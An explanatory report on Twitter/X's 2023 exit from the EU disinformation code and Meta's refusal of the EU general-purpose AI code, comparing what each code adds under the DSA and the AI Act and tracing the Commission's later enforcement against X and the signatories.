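# Twitter's exit from the EU disinformation code and Meta's refusal of the EU code for general-purpose AI

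## How Twitter left the disinformation code

In May 2023 Twitter, the social network now called X, left the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation (the Disinformation Code). In July 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, refused to sign a different voluntary code, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the AI Code). Unlike Meta, Twitter was giving up commitments it had already made. Each code is tied to a binding EU law that covers a company whether or not it signs, and the significance of leaving or refusing to sign depends largely on that law.

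A voluntary code here is a published list of commitments that a company accepts by signing. The EU uses such codes for co-regulation, in which a law sets a duty in general terms and a code, drawn up with industry or outside experts, supplies the detail.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, is the law behind the Disinformation Code. Its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms, which the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) defines as services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. Their providers must assess systemic risks, meaning harms to society as a whole that arise from a service's design or use, and then take measures to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, shares enforcement with national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators.

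The law behind the AI Code is the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages. Some of its duties concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the companies that provide them. Twitter and Meta therefore both turned down codes promoted by the Commission, which also enforces the laws behind those codes.

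### What Twitter had signed

The first Disinformation Code dates from 2018. A Commission assessment in 2020 found that platforms applied it unevenly across countries and that it lacked proper monitoring, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the revision. In 2021 the Commission published guidance on strengthening the code but left the writing to signatories and organisations considering joining. The signatories hired a consultancy, Valdani, Vicari and Associates, to help them draft it, and Oreste Pollicino, a law professor at Bocconi University, acted as honest broker. The Commission does not formally endorse the code, according to its *Signatories of the 2022 Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*, but it considers that the text as a whole meets its expectations.

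Pingen (2022), in *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*, counted 44 commitments and 128 measures in the new code. (The code's website now lists 43 and 128.) Each commitment is a general promise, and its measures are concrete steps towards it. Most measures come with reporting items, which are either descriptions of what the company did or figures, often for each member state. Commitment 30 in *The Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation 2022* (2022), for example, is to cooperate with fact-checkers. A signatory makes agreements with independent fact-checking organisations to cover every member state, pays them a fair contribution, and reports how many agreements it has in each language. Commitment 31 is to use the fact-checkers' work on the signatory's own service. Other chapters cover advertising revenue, political ads, fake accounts and researchers' access to data.

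Signatories had six months to carry out their commitments and one more month to submit a first "baseline" report. After that, very large online platforms were to report every six months and other signatories once a year.

No signatory has to accept every commitment in the code. Each one lists the commitments it accepts in a subscription document and explains why any it leaves out are not relevant to its services. To leave the code, a signatory only has to notify the Task-force, a standing body of signatories and outside experts that the Commission chairs. The withdrawal clause sets no notice period and no penalty.

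Press reports give different numbers of signatories, mostly because the number changed over time. There were 34 at the launch on 16 June 2022, according to the European Commission's *Disinformation* (2022). Quartz's *Twitter has withdrawn from an EU deal to combat disinformation* gave 38 in May 2023. The Commission's list has since grown to more than 40 names, and neither Twitter nor X is on it. Most signatories are fact-checkers, advertising bodies, technology suppliers and campaign or research groups. The Commission counted only five companies as major online platforms: Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter.

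### From the takeover to the exit

Twitter signed the new code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. He took over during the six-month implementation period and then cut most of the staff. The cuts emptied the Brussels office, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter withdraws from EU disinformation code, commissioner says* (2023), so the people who dealt with the EU daily were gone by the time the first report was due.

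The baseline reports came out in February 2023, three months before Twitter left the code. The European Commission's press release on them, *Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023), criticised only Twitter by name, saying its report was "short of data" and had nothing on its commitments to fact-checkers. Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president for values and transparency, said she was "disappointed" and asked for "a more serious commitment". *Nowhere to hide/ Twitter 2.0*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, goes further, reporting that Twitter supplied nothing under either the descriptive or the numerical items. Twitter wrote instead that it would talk to "the relevant stakeholders" about the best way to give details of its compliance with the DSA.

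Meanwhile, on 25 April 2023, the Commission designated Twitter a very large online platform under the DSA, which gave the company four months to comply. Twitter clearly exceeded the user threshold. That February it had reported an average of 59.8 million logged-in monthly users in the EU, and another 41.1 million who used the site without logging in, according to X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023).

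The European Conservative's *Twitter Pulls Out of EU’s Anti-Disinformation Code*, citing the news site Euractiv, dates the first warning to a meeting on 24 May. Hendrix (2023) recalled in *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* that rumours were circulating the next day. Late on Friday 26 May, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced on Twitter that the company had left the code.

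It is unclear whether Twitter ever publicly confirmed its exit. When an Associated Press reporter asked, Twitter sent an automated reply, according to the Jamaica Observer's *EU official says Twitter abandoned bloc’s voluntary pact against disinformation* (2023). Some months later, Engadget's *European Union report finds X has a major disinformation problem* stated that X had "announced" the exit in May, but the agency reports from that weekend relied on Breton's tweet. The exit itself is not in doubt, since the company is absent from the official list and Commission officials treated it as a non-signatory from then on. The code did not require the company to tell anyone but the Task-force that it was leaving.

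### Community Notes and the fact-checkers

The accounts of why Twitter left are second-hand. The European Conservative relayed that Twitter pointed to Community Notes, its system of notes that users write on other people's posts. PPC Land's *House committee exposes how EU's DSA targets American political speech*, an article about a July 2025 report by staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, states more bluntly that X left because the code mandated third-party fact-checkers, which X does not employ. That version suited the committee, which was attacking the DSA as a censorship law, but the two accounts are compatible.

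In its 2023 risk assessment, X described Community Notes as part of a move towards "community-based" moderation. Any contributor can propose a note, but it appears publicly only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Of more than 3,500 notes proposed on posts about the war in Ukraine, a little over 400 had appeared. A platform that relies on this method has reason to object to a code that asks it to sign paid contracts with professional fact-checkers in every member state.

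The text of the Disinformation Code gives some support to the opposing view, that the code could have accommodated Community Notes. Measure 17.1 covers tools that give users context on the content they see, which fairly describes a note. Under Measure 37.6, a signatory whose "practices and approaches evolve" can raise a commitment with the Task-force and, after discussion, amend its own subscription. Twitter could have asked to drop the fact-checking commitments and kept those on advertising, fake accounts and research data.

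Twitter might have struggled to opt out of the fact-checking commitments. The code lets signatories leave out commitments that are not relevant to their service, but the fact-checking measures are aimed at services that show users' posts. Twitter would have had to argue its case in a body chaired by the Commission, which had just complained about its gap on fact-checking. The dispute also cannot fully explain the exit, because it does not account for a baseline report that was blank on everything else. The loss of staff and the new owner's priorities seem to explain that better. Jourová also thought the change of management had played an important role, according to Agence Europe's *Věra Jourová believes Twitter made a mistake by leaving EU code*.

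In the same 2023 assessment, X scored its controls against disinformation in elections, including Community Notes, as "ad-hoc", the second-weakest of five grades, and rated the remaining risk as high.

### What Breton and Jourová answered

Breton tweeted that Twitter had left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice against disinformation. "But obligations remain," he wrote, adding, "You can run but you can't hide." He warned that from 25 August the DSA would turn "fighting disinformation" into a legal duty, and that the Commission's staff would be ready to enforce it.

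Pitchers (2023), in *Twitter has chosen 'confrontation' with Brussels over disinformation code of conduct*, reported what Jourová told journalists on Monday 5 June, the day she met the remaining signatories. "We believe this is a mistake of Twitter," she said. "They chose confrontation." She acknowledged that the code was voluntary, but warned that Twitter had drawn attention to itself by leaving and that its "compliance with EU law will be scrutinised vigorously and urgently". She added that the company would have to comply with the DSA if it wanted to "make money in the European market".

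These statements were broadly right about the law, since the DSA would bind Twitter from 25 August with or without the code. Breton's phrase about "fighting disinformation" simplifies what the DSA requires. A very large online platform must assess and reduce systemic risks, including the deliberate manipulation of its service to spread disinformation, but it has no general duty to remove false posts. The penalties also came from the DSA. The Irish Times reported that failure to comply could cost a company up to 6% of its annual revenue, or even lead to a ban.

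Jourová also threatened Twitter with more urgent scrutiny for leaving, though neither the code nor the DSA provided that a company which left would be treated differently in this way from one which stayed. DSA Observatory, a research project on the law, read her statement as a sign that the Commission would not hesitate to use the prospect of infringement proceedings to make platforms comply with codes. If that reading is right, the code was less voluntary in practice than on paper. Her words also support a milder reading, that a regulator which no longer receives a company's six-monthly reports has good reason to examine that company more closely by other means.

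Twitter rejected the disinformation code but continued to cooperate with Brussels in other ways. After the exit it agreed to comply with the legally binding DSA, according to Silicon UK's *Twitter agrees to comply with new EU disinformation rules*, which relayed a Guardian report. On 21 and 22 June it hosted Commission staff at its San Francisco headquarters so they could check its preparations, including those on disinformation, and Breton attended the closing meeting. It also stayed in a separate voluntary EU code on illegal hate speech.

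When Breton wrote that obligations "remain", the DSA's risk duties did not yet apply to Twitter. They began on 25 August 2023, three months after Twitter left the code, so in the meantime the company had neither the code's commitments nor the DSA's risk duties to meet on disinformation. The code was still a freestanding industry agreement. According to its preamble, it only "aims to become" a code of conduct under the DSA, and it did not become one until July 2025. In late September 2023, with the risk duties in force, Jourová said Musk was not "off the hook" for having left the code. "You have to comply with the hard law," she said in remarks that DW reported.

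## What a voluntary code can bind under each law

Both the "hard law" that Jourová invoked against Twitter and the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs the related code. How much difference a code makes then depends on the answers to five questions, which apply to any voluntary code attached to a law.

| Question | Disinformation Code (DSA) | AI Code (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What duty exists without the code? | Very large online platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks | Model providers must document their models and respect copyright; the most advanced models carry risk duties too |
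| What does signing gain? | Evidence of risk reduction, at the price of audited commitments | An accepted way to show compliance |
| What does refusing cost? | Refusing a Commission invitation without explanation may count against the platform | The provider must show compliance by other adequate means |
| Can a signatory leave? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the Commission bind everyone to the code? | No | No, since July 2026 |

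### The duty without the code

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services regularly. As summarised in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act* (Griffin, 2024), these include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public security, public health and the wellbeing of minors. Disinformation is not listed separately, so it matters through its effects on the listed risks.

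Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the platform has found. It lists possible measures and lets the platform choose. Neither article specifies how many fact-checkers are enough, or whether a platform needs any, but the Disinformation Code supplies that kind of detail.

The AI Act is more specific. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which in this law means large-scale risk from the most advanced models. Their providers must test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how much testing is enough, but the AI Code's safety chapter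 does.

### What signing gains

Under Article 35(1)(h) of the DSA, a platform's measures against risk may include cooperating with other platforms through a code of conduct. The recitals, the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, help courts interpret its articles but create no duties of their own. Under Recital 104, following a code "may be considered" an appropriate measure, but joining and implementing one "should not in itself presume compliance". The Commission could therefore fine a signatory that had kept every promise in the code if the platform's measures still fell short of Article 35's requirements.

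Signing a code also widens a platform's audit. Article 37 of the DSA requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its legal duties and, if it has signed a DSA code, its commitments under that code. Böswald (2025) notes in *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* that a platform has one month to act on an auditor's recommendations and report back to the Commission.

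Article 45 of the DSA governs the codes themselves. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, "may invite" them to take the necessary action. Böswald reads this as a route to legal consequences, but the article provides only for an invitation, and a fine would still require a breach of the DSA.

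Under Article 75, a platform that the Commission has found in breach of the law must draw up an action plan, which may include a commitment to join a code. Under Recital 145, the Commission should consider whether the plan includes that commitment. Joining is still optional, but a platform that needs its plan accepted has a reason to offer it.

The AI Act gives signatories a clearer benefit. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator must start by assuming that the company meets the duties the standard covers. A company that follows a code gets no such presumption. It can offer its adherence as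 evidence, but the Commission can find that evidence insufficient.

EU lawmakers confirmed this when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and repeats that they grant no presumption of conformity. It also confirms that providers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

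The AI Act has no equivalent to the DSA's yearly audit of code commitments. Under Article 56, the AI Office need only aim for regular reports from participants. Signing the AI Code therefore adds less formal oversight than signing the Disinformation Code, and it gives the company a more definite way to prove compliance.

Code commitments can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments into account when it sets one. The article does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. Breaking commitments may give the Commission a reason for a higher fine. A company that kept its commitments can argue for a lower one, but a non-signatory has no code commitments to cite.

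### What refusing costs

The DSA's only text on refusal is also in recital 104. If a platform refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations", the Commission may take that into account, where relevant, when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. This does not cover a platform that was never invited or that properly explained its refusal. Even an unexplained refusal is only one factor in a finding about some other duty. The DSA does not define a proper explanation, but the natural one would be an account of what the platform does instead.

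Refusing a code has greater legal consequences under the AI Act because the articles themselves set them out. Under Article 53(4), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". Article 55(2) applies the same rule to the duties on systemic risk. The company has to work out its own method, document it and persuade the regulator that it is good enough.

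Recital 117 of the AI Act provides for alternative means of demonstrating compliance, both where codes or standards are unavailable and where providers "choose not to rely on those". The AI Office may invite every provider to join the code, under Article 56(7) in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, but the article attaches no consequence to declining. A company that refuses the AI Code must still demonstrate compliance, but unlike a platform under the DSA, it faces no provision that treats the refusal itself as a possible sign of a breach.

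Both the DSA and the AI Act impose fines for breaches of the law. For a hypothetical company with €100 billion in worldwide annual turnover, Article 74 of the DSA caps fines at 6% of turnover, or €6 billion. Article 101 of the AI Act caps them at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for this company is €3 billion. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If the company refused both codes but met its legal duties in other ways, the Commission would have no ground to fine it.

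Meta runs very large online platforms and also provides general-purpose models, so both ceilings apply to it. The two laws can also overlap where a platform has a built-in AI system. In recital 32 of the 2026 law, the European Parliament and Council ask the authorities in such cases to take account of earlier fines for the same conduct and keep the total proportionate.

### Leaving a code

Neither law sets out a procedure for leaving a code, so each code can set its own exit terms. Twitter only had to notify the Disinformation Code's Task-force. Recital 103 of the DSA protects the freedom "to decide whether to participate", and nothing in Article 45 removes that freedom after a company signs. A provider that left the AI Code would lose the right to rely on it and have to show alternative adequate means of compliance, like a company that had never joined.

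A signatory can also stay in a code and commit to less. Between 2022 and 2025, as the Disinformation Code was being converted into a DSA code, platforms cut the number of measures they had signed up to by 31%, and the number supporting fact-checkers by 64%. Böswald takes both figures from the campaign group Democracy Reporting International, and names Google, YouTube and Microsoft among those that retreated from fact-checking commitments. The platforms mainly argued that conversion would expose them to legal risk through the Article 37 audits.

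Böswald is not persuaded, because a platform that drops a measure from the code must then show that whatever replaces it satisfies the DSA. That is a fair answer if the Commission asks for proof. Until then, the platform benefits from dropping the measure, because auditors test only the commitments it has kept, and it can pass the audit of its code commitments by having made fewer of them. Leaving the code completely, as Twitter did, removes that part of the audit.

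### Binding every company to a code

The DSA gives the Commission no power to extend a code to companies that have not signed it. The Commission can invite platforms to help write a code and can publish guidelines under Article 35(3) that recommend particular measures. Otherwise it has to enforce Article 35 against one platform at a time.

An earlier version of Article 56(6) of the AI Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, let the Commission approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union" through an implementing act. This is a binding decision on how to apply a law, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it. Amendments in force by the end of July 2026 deleted that power, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Descriptions of the AI Code from before then are out of date on this point, including Böswald's remark that an implementing act might later make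 it binding.

The Commission appears never to have used its power to approve a code by implementing act. According to Recital 41 of the amending law, such approval was "not strictly necessary" for codes with so little legal effect, which suggests that the code had not already received it.

It is also doubtful that general validity would have forced the AI Code on Meta. The AI Act never defined the term. On the strongest reading, approval would have turned the code's measures into rules for every provider. But Article 53(4) offers alternative adequate means to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, and that option would make no sense if approval bound everybody. The better reading is that approval would have given the code firmer standing across the EU and left non-signatories with the same burden of proof as before. In practice the Commission might have held their alternatives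 more strictly to the code's level. (The word "approved" is still in Article 53(4), although the approval procedure has gone. Recital 41 deals with this by treating an assessment of adequacy as sufficient.)

Under Article 56(9), the Commission may set common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 that bind signatories and non-signatories alike. It may do so if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. But the AI Code met the deadline, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate in August 2025. The Commission would have to reverse that judgment before imposing common rules, so it cannot impose them simply because a company has declined to sign.

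### Whether DSA codes are mandatory in practice

Some legal scholars think the word "voluntary" is misleading for the largest platforms. Within weeks of Twitter's exit, Vander Maelen and Griffin, in *Twitter’s retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2023), asked whether legally voluntary codes had become obligatory in practice. A year later, Griffin argued that taking part is "effectively mandatory" for very large platforms and search engines.

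The argument is that a cautious legal department would sign a code, because Articles 34 and 35 are vague and leave the Commission wide discretion over which measures are enough. A platform that designs its own measures cannot know whether the Commission will accept them. Joining a code is the simplest way to show effort, and an unexplained refusal may count against the platform. If the Commission finds a breach, the code can come up again as a remedy under Article 75.

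If that is right, it raises a problem of legitimacy. Companies and the Commission would negotiate rules on contested questions of speech, and those rules would be enforced with fines without a vote in a parliament. Vander Maelen and Griffin warned that the threat of DSA proceedings could push platforms into "voluntarily" suppressing content that is legal but politically controversial.

Böswald is more moderate, arguing that refusal "does not necessarily imply noncompliance" but obliges a very large platform to explain clearly how it will otherwise meet its duties. This is closer to the text of the DSA, which calls the codes voluntary several times and criticises only refusals without proper explanation. Griffin also counts a bad audit report among the pressures to take part. But the audit covers only commitments a platform has already made, so it encourages platforms to keep their commitments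 and may lead a nervous company to make fewer. The cuts before July 2025 suggest that large platforms saw it that way. However, X is the only platform that has left the 2022 code completely, so the others evidently still saw some value in staying.

Böswald overstates the burden in one place, claiming that non-signatories "must prove they meet equivalent standards". Article 35 requires effective measures but does not make the code the standard for judging them. X could in principle defend Community Notes as its answer to disinformation without hiring any fact-checkers. But it would have to show that the notes work, and in its own 2023 assessment it had rated its controls on election disinformation as weak. Following the code would have been much easier for a platform in that position, which is the strongest support for Griffin's view.

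Most of this legal pressure did not exist when Twitter left. The DSA's rules on auditing code commitments and on refusing an invitation did not cover the Disinformation Code until the code gained Article 45 status in July 2025. Since then the Commission has been able to invite X back and take an unexplained refusal into account. In November 2025 Böswald found that the Commission had not yet treated a failure to follow a code as a breach of Article 35. The Commission fined X in December 2025, but for breaching other duties.

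## What happened to X after it left

The Commission fined X €120 million two and a half years after the company left the Disinformation Code. The fine would count as a consequence of leaving if its legal grounds depended on the code, or if the Commission had treated X more harshly than it treated the platforms that stayed.

### The investigation

X's duties under the DSA began on 28 August 2023, according to *Commission Decision* (2025), the full text of the European Commission's decision to fine the company. Breton had announced 25 August, but the duties began four months after the Commission notified the company. X had to submit a risk assessment to the Commission by 28 August and missed the deadline. On 5 September the Commission wrote to X asking about risks to public debate and elections, and the assessment arrived nine days later. The letter is consistent with the urgent scrutiny Jourová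 had promised, but the missed deadline would have justified sending one to any platform.

In October 2023 the Commission sent X a formal request for information covering ten articles of the DSA. On 18 December it opened proceedings, the first under the DSA, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission suspected X of mishandling illegal content, misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers. It also questioned whether X's measures against information manipulation, including Community Notes, worked.

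Only the part on information manipulation dealt directly with disinformation. It was based on the duties to assess and reduce risks in Articles 34 and 35, which also apply to the code's signatories.

In July 2024 the Commission issued preliminary findings on the checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access. Such findings are provisional, and the company can reply to them. The Commission left illegal content and information manipulation for later. X disputed the findings that September and wrote again in February 2025 to ask for "prompt feedback or guidance". The Commission answered that it would examine X's points and was available for discussions. It issued the fine on 5 December 2025.

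### The grounds of the fine

The US House Judiciary Committee made the decision public in January 2026. Fabbri (2026) reviewed the evidence in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

The Commission objected to the checkmarks under Article 25, which bans deceptive design. Twitter had given checkmarks to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X sold them to subscribers, including anonymous ones, but kept the old design and the word "verified". Human reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each account. The checkmark made subscribers look authoritative, and they also reached a larger audience because X ranked their replies higher.

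Article 39 requires very large online platforms to keep a searchable public archive of the ads they show. To search X's archive, users had to choose one country, one advertiser and a date range, which made it hard to discover campaigns they did not already know about. Each report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it was empty, because the tool always ran 100 update checks of two seconds each. A French research institute found that the archive held only 58% of the ads a sample of French users had seen.

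Under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, platforms must give qualifying researchers access to public data for work on systemic risks. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of applications. By default, successful applicants could collect a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed.

The three duties have some bearing on disinformation, because a false claim is more convincing when it comes from an account that looks verified, and outsiders need ad archives and platform data to trace influence campaigns. But the Commission did not have to show that X had let disinformation spread, and the duties also apply to companies that signed the code.

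X argued that the DSA's wording was vague, that there was no case law or guidance, and that its auditors' report confirmed the rules could be read in different ways. The European Commission replied that the law's novelty could lower a fine but not rule one out. It also refused to accept the audit's outcome "at face-value". For signatories, this means that even a favourable audit does not settle whether a platform has complied with the law.

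### What changed in 2026

The Commission has neither found X in breach over disinformation nor cleared it. On the day of the fine, it said it was still investigating X's measures against illegal content and information manipulation, in a statement reprinted by EU Reporter. Seven weeks later, in background text carried by IT-Online, it said the rest of the 2023 case covered reports of illegal content, measures against such content, and recommender systems, which choose the posts users see. That list omitted information manipulation, but the Commission may have just shortened the description, since it has recorded no decision to drop that part.

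On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI that is built into X. The investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended its 2023 case on recommender systems. It had already asked X about Grok in September 2025, including about antisemitic content the chatbot had produced that summer. Disinformation could come up in either inquiry, but both are based on X's duties to manage risk under the DSA, not on the code.

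X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the decision in court. The case was still pending then, so the court could still reject the Commission's reading of the three articles.

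X also had to submit an action plan on its ad archive and researchers' access. Joining the code could have counted in the plan's favour, but in the fine decision the European Commission required the plan to include an independent audit and did not require X to join the code.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised to improve searches and speed up responses in its ad archive, give eligible researchers free data, and drop the contract terms that ban them from collecting public posts automatically (scraping). It has six months to make the changes and must then have them audited. The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission responded by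 clarifying several points that X must consider.

After finding X in breach, the Commission accepted a plan whose announced measures do not include joining the Disinformation Code. This is the best evidence in the record that a platform can stay outside the code.

### What signatories faced

The table below uses the European Commission's log of its steps under the DSA, as of 6 November 2026, and adds a finding against Meta from December. It covers the five companies that the Commission had counted as major platforms in the 2022 code.

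| Company | Position on the code | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Left in May 2023 | December 2023, January 2026 | July 2024 | €120 million fine; other parts open |
| Meta | Stayed | April and May 2024 | October 2025; April, July and December 2026 | No fine |
| TikTok | Stayed | February, April and December 2024 | May and October 2025; February, July and November 2026 | Two sets of binding commitments; no fine |
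| Google | Stayed | None | None | Requests for information only |
| Microsoft | Stayed | None | None | Requests for information only |

X is the only one of the five that the Commission has fined under the DSA. The Commission's other two DSA fines went to shopping platforms, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. But the Commission has also investigated Meta and TikTok, which stayed in the code, and has sent each of them more sets of preliminary findings than it sent X.

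Some of those cases concern the same duties. The Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's ad archive in May 2025. On the day it fined X, it accepted TikTok's binding commitments to show each ad in full and update the archive within 24 hours, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. TikTok avoided a fine on that point by agreeing to change its archive, whereas X contested the findings. TikTok's code membership may have made a settlement easier, but a non-signatory can offer binding commitments too.

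TikTok also faced open cases on researchers' access to data and election risks. The Commission had opened the election case in December 2024, twelve days after ordering the company to preserve data on the Romanian elections. The Commission's April 2024 case against Meta covers disinformation campaigns and deceptive advertising, and its October 2025 findings against Meta also cover researchers' access to data.

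On 3 December 2026, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission has not gone this far against X under the duties to assess and reduce risks, which its preliminary findings against X did not cover.

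It is harder to tell whether leaving made the Commission act sooner. The Commission opened its case against X two months before its first against TikTok and four months before its first against Meta, which fits Jourová's warning. But X had also missed the deadline for its risk assessment, and it had closed Twitter's academic data programme in spring 2023, around the time it left the code. Its new owner, Elon Musk, was changing the company and was in several disputes with Brussels. With only one company to study, there is no way to separate the effect of leaving from the effect of his other changes. The overlap in legal grounds suggests that X would have faced much the same case if it had stayed and behaved in the same way.

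### How well the signatories kept the code

Companies could stay in the code without keeping its commitments. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examined the first reports by Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, which were published in early 2023 and totaled 859 pages. Two coders independently checked whether the answer on each measure was complete and scored it from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The lead authors settled disagreements.

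Google scored 2.1 on average, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0, the lowest possible score. The other four companies failed to give full descriptions for 49% of the measures that required them, and full figures for 58% of the measures that required those. Twitter gave no full descriptions or figures for any of these measures. Many sections of its report were empty, and the text often seemed to be copied from its website.

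The coding was strict and counted an answer as incomplete if it omitted one relevant aspect. It also graded what the companies reported, which can differ from what they did. Instagram, for example, answered a question about tools for media literacy and critical thinking with a campaign on privacy settings and screen time. Even so, Twitter's score shows that the public lost very little information when the company left, because it was already reporting almost nothing.

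In *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Botan and Meyer (2025) evaluated how companies carried out the code from January to June 2024. They did the study for the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded research network. X no longer reported by then, so the study covers seven services from the four remaining companies. Two reviewers per service checked the companies' reports on eight commitments about users, researchers and fact-checkers against outside evidence. Botan and Meyer also surveyed 91 experts in 25 countries about whether the companies' efforts worked.

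Only four of the 32 compliance ratings were "high", two for Google and two for TikTok. Meta got six "partial" and two "low", and Microsoft got "low" on all eight, though Botan and Meyer noted that its services carry different risks. The experts' views did not always match the compliance ratings. They rated TikTok's support for fact-checkers "very poor", although its reports earned "partial" on all three fact-checking commitments. They rated Meta's support for researchers "excellent", although its reports earned no "high" rating in that area. A regulator that relied on the code reports would therefore have an incomplete picture of what the platforms achieve.

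Neither study can show whether X handled disinformation worse than the signatories after it left, because the first covers reports from before the exit and the second does not include X.

### Fewer commitments before the conversion

In October 2024 the signatories asked the Commission and the Board to assess the code as a code of conduct under the DSA. By the time the Commission published the companies' new subscription documents on 22 January 2025, they had cut their commitments heavily. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared them with the documents of 2022. The average service had gone from 77 measures to 53, out of 132. (The group reaches 132 by counting four commitments as measures in their own right.)

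Measures supporting fact-checkers fell the most, followed by measures on political advertising (55%) and support for researchers (52%). Microsoft made the largest cuts, from 99 measures to 47 for LinkedIn and from 75 to 33 for Bing. TikTok went from 114 to 72 and YouTube from 77 to 58. Facebook went only from 112 to 96, but Meta, which had announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, warned that it would keep reviewing its fact-checking commitments. TikTok made its remaining fact-checking promises conditional on similar services doing the same.

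The companies' reasons varied in quality. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the political advertising measures because they do not allow such ads, although Democracy Reporting International pointed out that a ban also needs enforcement and reporting. LinkedIn argued that fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, but it had rated the risk from election misinformation as high in its own 2024 risk assessment. Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube. Botan and Meyer had given Google "high" ratings for cooperating with fact-checkers and using their work in the first half of 2024, so the measures had evidently been practicable a few months earlier.

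The Commission and the Board separately endorsed the code on 13 February 2025 (Hermanns, 2025, *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*), and it took effect as a DSA code of conduct on 1 July 2025. All the major platforms took part "with the notable exception of X", according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*. By then, X's position was closer to that of some signatories than it had been in 2023, because Google and Microsoft had also rejected the code's fact-checking measures while remaining members. Neither has faced formal DSA proceedings.

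### Whether the code is worth the effort

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a non-profit that researches disinformation, argued in July 2026 that the code had from the start risked wasting political capital and civil society resources that DSA enforcement badly needed. The code has no sanctions of its own, so a company can take part, claim to respect it and still fail to reduce the risks. It also does not define success. Counting deleted posts or banned accounts measures activity, and stopping ten harmful incidents is a poor result if there were a hundred. EU DisinfoLab added that the Board had not even mentioned the code at its most recent meeting.

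X's case supports part of this criticism. X did not even submit a complete report under the code, but the Commission later used the DSA to get the company to promise changes to its ad archive and to researchers' access to its data.

The best argument for keeping the code is that its signatories report details that the DSA does not require. Democracy Reporting International, a signatory since 2023, pointed out that the code's reports had been the only regular source of figures on how many researchers applied for data under Article 40(12) and how many the platforms accepted. X stopped supplying those reports when it left, and its 95.8% rejection rate became public only through the leaked fine decision. The code also covered WhatsApp and Messenger when the DSA's duties for very large platforms did not. In Democracy Reporting International's experience, contact with fact-checkers and campaign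 groups through the code had led platforms to act in time against some disinformation.

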